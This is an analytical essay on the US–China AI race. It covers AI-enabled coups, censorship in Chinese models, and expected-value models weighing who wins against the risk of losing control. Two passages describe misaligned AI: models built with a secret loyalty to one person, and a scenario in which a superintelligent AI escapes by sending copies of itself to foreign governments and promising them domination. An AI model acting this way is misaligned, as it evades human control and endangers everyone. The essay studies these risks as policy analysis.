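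A greater danger is that a small group could use AI to seize power. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and enough members got in to vote down the decree within about three hours. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove the protection that reluctant soldiers provide. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into models that the army later adopts. A group with sole access to the best AI could also use it to plan a coup and develop weapons that nobody else could match.

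All of this could happen in either country. The United States has more obstacles, including independent courts, state governments and several rival AI companies. China's army already answers to the party, but the party's leader still depends on people. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the army. If AI ended the leader's dependence on people, it could turn party rule into permanent personal rule. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* thought it naive to expect restraint from either side, because American presidents and Chinese party leaders both reach the top by seeking power.

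OscarD agrees that American democracy is at risk but thinks a risk of dictatorship is better than starting with one. Whether he is right depends on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose, for illustration, that a democratic future is worth 100, continued party rule 40 and an American dictatorship 20, and that China has a 5% chance of becoming democratic. A Chinese lead is then worth 43 on average, and an American lead is worth more if American democracy has at least a 29% chance of surviving. If an American dictatorship is instead worth −100, democracy would need about a 72% chance. One reader of the essay expected American outcomes to vary more than Chinese ones, which would make both the best and the worst outcomes more likely under an American lead.

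How the United States wins could also change the odds. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion couldn't imagine the government leaving private companies in charge as they approached superintelligence. If Washington nationalized the laboratories to stay ahead of China, the president might control the world's most capable AI. That would weaken American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

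### Whether American and Chinese models express different values

Researchers can't observe how a future government would behave, but they can test the AI models that each country's developers have already built. The largest and best-documented difference is political censorship. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from 2023 and 2025 on 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally asking each question 100 times. When the questions were in Chinese, none of the American models refused more than 3% of the time. Among the Chinese models, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. Sometimes a model gave a false answer instead of refusing. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist.

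Pan and Xu suspect that government rules are the main cause of the gap between Chinese and American models. Since August 2023, China has required AI services to uphold "core socialist values". By November 2025, 611 services had completed the registration required before a public launch, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which makes a general difference in technology or caution a less likely explanation. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the rules took effect, but its academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

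In a cleaner test, Liu, Yu and colleagues (*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, 2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, for help with lawful political activities in Chinese, American or invented cities. The requests differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. They were also more reluctant to help organize people than to help express an opinion, even when the organizers supported the government. Earlier research found the same priority in Chinese social media censorship, where officials tolerated much criticism but suppressed collective action.

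The overall gap between the two countries' models was less certain. After Liu and colleagues adjusted for reluctance on other harmful requests, Chinese models were 18 percentage points more reluctant than American ones on political requests. But 17 of the 70 possible ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produced a difference at least that large, and the gap disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini.

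Tests of refusals may miss much of the censorship in newer models. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models that can interpret images describe politically sensitive photographs. Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals became rarer, but descriptions that followed the Chinese government's account became more common. For example, a model might describe the man who blocked a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as part of a military parade. All nine models were fairly small, and the Qwen generations also differed in size and design, so the trend may not hold for the largest systems. The trend would be worrying because users may not notice when an answer is distorted, whereas a refusal is obvious.

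The US government has also found censorship in Chinese models. Its standards agency, NIST, tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model from late 2025, and reported that its answers agreed with about 26% of a set of Chinese Communist Party talking points when tested in Chinese, but only 7% in English. NIST also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did. NIST may be biased because it belongs to one of the two rival governments, but university researchers have found differences in the same direction.

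On moral questions with little connection to Chinese politics, models from the two countries are much more alike. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models released up to mid-2025, and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On questions from the World Values Survey, the Chinese models leaned towards American answers about nine-tenths as strongly as the American models did. The Chinese models also rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, made little difference.

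Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the causes, because companies keep their training data secret. Possible causes are that about half of the text on the web is in English, that developers in both countries train models to be harmless by similar methods, and that Chinese companies may have trained on the output of American models. Other evidence is more mixed. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that Qwen matched measures of Chinese culture, such as acceptance of hierarchy, but DeepSeek didn't. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) compared how often models refused requests about Wikipedia topics between July and September 2025. DeepSeek's refusal rate was 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 1.2% for GPT-5 and 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but its refusals were concentrated on subjects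 such as the persecution of intellectuals in China.

Similar answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence that the two states would use AI similarly. A government could still use a model with American views on divorce to run a surveillance system. Whose orders a model obeys matters much more for premise 2, and none of these studies tested that.

The language of a question affects how both American and Chinese models answer it. *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven Chinese, American and European models on 21 disputed inventions in twelve languages. The models mentioned Alexander Popov as an inventor of radio in 85% of answers in Russian and about half of those in other languages. Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type in China four centuries before Gutenberg, appeared 19 percentage points more often in answers in Chinese. This is probably because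 people write more about their own country's inventors, and models learn from that writing.

A government can exploit the same process. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) found that about 1.6% of the documents in a large public collection of Chinese-language training data shared long passages with articles that the state had scripted or selected. For some political topics, the share was almost 24%. After the American model Llama 2 was given extra training on only 6,400 state-scripted news articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answers.

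This experiment is the strongest causal evidence in the field, although nobody knows how closely it resembles the way companies train their largest models. Waight and colleagues also found signs of the effect in products already in use. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about Chinese politics in both languages, human judges found the Chinese version more favourable to Beijing 75% of the time. Explanations based on training data and on the state overlap, because Beijing can influence American models without regulating them, by controlling what people write in Chinese.

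A model's politics seem to depend on its developer as well as its country. Refusal rates among Chinese models, for example, range from 10% to 60%. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and then rate how favourable the descriptions were. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong's opposition politicians more favourably, and Chinese models answering in Chinese did the same for Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. But models from the same country also differed. Google's favoured progressive figures more than xAI's did, and Alibaba's was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's.

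The refusals about China probably come mainly from the state, because companies must satisfy its regulators. Training data probably explains most of the effect of language and much of the similarity on moral questions. Differences between models from the same country suggest that developers also have an influence. These are judgements, because researchers cannot assign models to countries at random.

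Later developers can also undo what the first ones did. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that one of DeepSeek's open models claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model other developers derived from it acknowledged evidence of "internment-type facilities". Chinese companies release many of their best models openly, so they can't make others keep the restrictions. The leading American companies mostly sell access to models they keep on their own computers, so they can continue to decide what those models refuse as long as customers depend on them.

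## How the winner's identity compares with the risk of losing control

The differences between the United States and China matter only if people stay in charge of the AI they build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers for a state that races: a rival may overtake the state, the race may cause a war, or a superintelligent AI may dominate everyone, including the state that built it. Earlier arms races carried only the first two dangers.

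Premise 5 is that the difference between the possible winners is large compared with the other stakes. To test it, we need to know how much extra risk of losing control a state should accept for a better chance of winning.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a victory by the preferred state is worth 1, a rival's victory is worth v, and loss of control is worth 0. Suppose also that without racing, the preferred state has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner, whichever state it is, has a 10% risk of losing control of its AI. Racing raises the preferred state's chance of winning to 80% and the risk of losing control to 20%.

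Without racing, people keep control 90% of the time, so the expected value is:

0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5v) = 0.45 + 0.45v

With racing, they keep control 80% of the time:

0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2v) = 0.64 + 0.16v

Racing is better if 0.64 + 0.16v is more than 0.45 + 0.45v, which is true when v is below about 0.66. Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be half as good as their own side's (v = 0.5) should therefore race, but someone who thinks it would be three-quarters as good (v = 0.75) should not.

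If v is negative, a rival's victory is worse than losing control, and the case for racing becomes much stronger. At v = −0.5, racing is worth 0.56 and not racing is worth 0.225. At v = −1, not racing is worth 0, so racing is better at any risk short of certain disaster. Someone who expects the rival to impose a permanent, cruel tyranny could consistently hold this view, but it would justify almost any recklessness.

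The threshold also depends on how much risk racing adds. In the table, racing still raises the chance of winning from 50% to 80%, and the risk without racing is still 10%.

| Risk of losing control with racing | Racing is better if v is below |
|---|---|
| 10% (no added risk) | 1.00 |
| 12% | 0.93 |
| 15% | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.35 |
| 40% | 0.09 |
| 50% | −0.14 |

If racing added only two percentage points of risk, even a mild preference between the states would justify it. But racing may also achieve less than the example assumes. If the rival responds by racing, the preferred state's chance of winning might rise only to 55%. With a 20% risk of losing control, racing would then be slightly worse than not racing, even for someone who thought a rival's victory was as bad as a disaster (0.44 against 0.45).

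The example also assumes that both states are equally likely to lose control. Amodei thinks Chinese projects would be more careless. Suppose the rival's AI has a 30% chance of escaping without a race and a 40% chance with one, while the preferred state's risks stay at 10% and 20%. The threshold for v then rises from 0.66 to 0.83, because a careless rival's victory is less likely to be worth anything.

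However, v depends on what the preferred state would do after winning. Suppose that a democratic American future is worth 100, an American dictatorship 20, a Chinese victory 43 and loss of control 0. If American democracy has a 75% chance of surviving, an American victory is worth 80 on average, so v is 43/80, or 0.54, and racing is better. If democracy has only a 50% chance, an American victory is worth 60, so v is 43/60, or 0.72, and racing is worse.

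Reducing the risk of losing control by one percentage point is often worth more than raising the chance of winning by one point. Starting from the position without a race, this is true whenever v is above about 0.29. Racing can still be worthwhile at higher values of v because, in this example, it adds three points to the chance of winning for each point of added risk. Nobody knows the real ratio. As for the starting risk, Katja Grace (2022) reported in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey seemed to put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10%.

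### How enmity creates risk

The worked comparison treats the added risk as given. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model that risk as depending on how much the competitors mind losing to one another.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

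A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the team's "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore equals 1 − v in the worked comparison, so the threshold of 0.66 for v corresponds to an enmity of 0.34. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would correspond to a negative v.

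Suppose first that n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and all choose the same safety level. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e to it, but only if the AI works, so the benefit is ε × se/μ. The cost is ε/n, since the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway and its AI is now slightly more dangerous. The benefit and the cost balance when:

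s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. Below that point, halving enmity doubles safety.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. It would then get about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. The leader can be only as safe as it can afford to be without tempting the second team to do this, which gives:

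s = Δ/e

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.2. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe with the same lead.

The table gives the overall risk of disaster for two teams when μ is 0.5.

| Enmity (e) | Value of a rival's win (v) | Risk if nobody knows anyone's capability | Risk if everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
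| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0% | 42% |

These percentages aren't forecasts, because μ is arbitrary and the teams choose their safety only once. But the model's account of how enmity affects safety is plausible. The e in the second formula is the enmity of the team that is behind, so if the United States leads, how cautious it can be depends on how much China fears an American victory, as well as on the size of the American lead. Reassuring the rival about what the winner would do could therefore be as useful as getting further ahead.

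In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simple race game were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. Players in a game are a poor substitute for governments, but the result suggests that a trailing state's fear of losing deserves as much attention as the leading state's ambition.

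Enmity does its damage even if it rests on a mistake. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model and gives each team's expected payoff as:

expected safety × (1/n + (n − 1)/n × (1 − e))

Exaggerating the difference between the two states would make both of them much worse off. Suppose a rival's victory would really be worth 0.75, μ is 0.5, and nobody knows either team's capability. If both teams know what a rival's victory would be worth, they choose total safety, and each can expect 0.875. If both wrongly believe it would be worth nothing, they cut safety to 0.25, and the true expected value falls to about 0.22.

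Armstrong and colleagues also found that the teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. A newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarized in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), finds instead that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high. The two models probably disagree about hidden capabilities because Armstrong's teams choose only once, whereas firms that keep competing can hold back on condition that their rivals do too, and need to see whether they have. The contest between the United States and China is much more like the second case.

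Rivalry could also help an AI escape. Rendall and colleagues cite a scenario by Lukas Gloor in which a superintelligent AI sends copies of its source code to foreign governments that have little to lose, and promises to help them dominate the world. A government would be more likely to accept if it thought its rivals' victory would be as bad as a disaster.

### How bad a rival's victory would be

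Many supporters of racing put v close to zero. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which called Chinese dominance of AI "the single greatest risk", and Aschenbrenner, who warned that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". If the winner could make a dictatorship permanent, as Aschenbrenner fears, people might survive but have no prospect of a free future.

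In an imagined conversation with a friend, Grace suggests that any humans with vast intelligence at their disposal would have a similar chance of creating a good future. The friend replies that the other side might be more foolish, and might lock in some version of its values before anyone had time to think it through. The friend adds that even if survival is unlikely and most survivors would waste the future, so much is at stake in the remaining cases that it matters who is in charge.

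The friend's reply is a good one, and Grace doesn't claim to refute it. She builds simple games to show that it doesn't settle the matter. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs each player 1 unit, and a player who ends up with more weapons takes 10 units from the other. It always pays to build. Grace then adds a 50% chance that any building destroys everything, at a cost of 10 units to each player. The expected payoffs to the first player become:

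| | Rival builds | Rival doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| First player builds | −6 | −1 |
| First player doesn't build | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by copying the other. With the same costs and prizes, building is always better if the chance of destruction is below 45% and never better if it is above 90%.

This game favors the case for racing because it assumes that losing to the rival is as bad as destruction, a loss of 10 units. If losing to the rival were only half as bad, at 5 units, a player would have reason to join a race the rival had already started only if the chance of destruction was below 80%, instead of 90%. Restraint is easier to justify against a less terrible rival, but in this game the danger still has to be very high before a player should refuse to match a rival who is certain to build.

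Unlike the game, Grace's more detailed model allows one side's safety research to help the other. In one set of assumptions, an unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in something mediocre. The rival is racing as fast as it can and is somewhat more likely to spoil the future, even with AI that works as intended. Half of any safety work carries over to the other side. Grace finds that it's still best to put everything into safety, even though this cuts the chance of winning from 50% to zero, because a safe win by the rival is worth more than an unsafe win of one's own.

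The result depends on rivals using one another's safety research. If Chinese developers ignored American work, or couldn't see it, the United States would give up its chance of winning for nothing. Grace acknowledges that these models probably aren't very good and that plausible changes to the numbers can reverse the advice. But the models do show that racing isn't justified just because the rival is worse and is already racing.

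Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar position by considering only national self-interest. Supporters of racing treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only the other side races. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum score racing alone at only 3, because the leader might not achieve domination, and mutual racing at only 1. With these scores, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but still does better to race if its rival races.

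These critics of racing take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race, the case that most worries their opponents. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that restraint makes a race less likely. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace 2026) compares racing countries to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Seeing other cities do this is not evidence that the horses contain treasure.

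### Whether loss of control is a different kind of stake

People who doubt that anyone can predict the long-run effects of an American or a Chinese victory often make an exception for AI takeover. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that this is inconsistent. If AI systems took control, they would probably build a growing civilization of their own. Anyone who calls that bad in the long run is judging that this civilization would be worse than one run by humans. Preferring American to Chinese dominance is also a judgement about who should control the future, and MacAskill sees no strong reason to think that people can make the first judgement but not the second.

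If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilization eventually. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at about 50%. Preventing human extinction would therefore mostly affect who lives here, rather than whether anyone does.

One reply is that any two human-run futures would resemble each other far more than either would resemble one run by AI. Americans and Chinese people feel pain, love their children and get bored, whereas a badly aligned AI might pursue almost any goal. MacAskill answers that human-run futures could still differ enormously in value. His argument shows that nobody who worries about AI takeover can dismiss the winner's identity on principle. But it doesn't establish whether v is 0.1 or 0.9, and the resemblance between human societies is still a reason to favour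 the higher end.

His point also raises a doubt about valuing loss of control at exactly 0. Rendall and colleagues note that some writers expect a superintelligence to adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and fully rational. Philosophers dispute this, and an AI could understand such values without acting on them. If an AI civilization were worth 0.2 instead of 0, the threshold in the worked comparison would rise from 0.66 to about 0.72, and racing would be easier to justify because losing control would be less bad. If an AI civilization produced vast suffering, its value would be negative and the threshold would fall.

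### Calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development of the most advanced AI. The proposal from Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives great weight to which state wins. He wants companies in democracies to slow down together, and their governments then to seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. He thinks even one or two extra years spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger, but he rejects a pause and would slow down only as far as the American lead allows.

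Within that limit, Amodei's proposal doesn't depend much on how bad a Chinese victory would be. If the United States can lower the risk of losing control without reducing its chance of winning, it should do so whether v is 0.1 or 0.9. The winner's identity matters once the lead has run out and more caution would mean letting China overtake the United States. Amodei would stop slowing down at that point, whereas someone with a high v might keep slowing down.

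Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to even this much restraint and endorses Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. This objection depends almost entirely on the importance of who wins, and it is convincing only if slowing down would make the United States lose its lead.

Several other proposals would make sense whichever state one prefers. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve safety, both alone and with China, and to avoid provoking a race. They consider being overtaken a real danger, but their case depends mainly on the possibility that AI itself, rather than either state, would end up in control. Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The pact wouldn't require trust, but each side would need enough confidence that the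 other was also holding back. An article from the Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies can't manage dangers on this scale, and that the United Nations should begin work on verification before the next major leap in capability. The article proposes giving the power to restrict the most dangerous systems to a body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition.

These proposals don't require deciding whose victory would be better, but they do require a rival that agrees and a way to check what it does. Amodei's plan also needs Chinese agreement, at least for its final step, and his concern about who wins makes that harder to get. Stan reports that the September essay also called on Washington to withhold chipmaking equipment from China and crack down on its remote access to data centres abroad. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue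 that Beijing won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to use the threat of throttling trade to get a mutual slowdown. Such a threat might get China to negotiate, but if it also convinced Beijing that an American victory would be intolerable, it would increase the enmity that makes a race dangerous.
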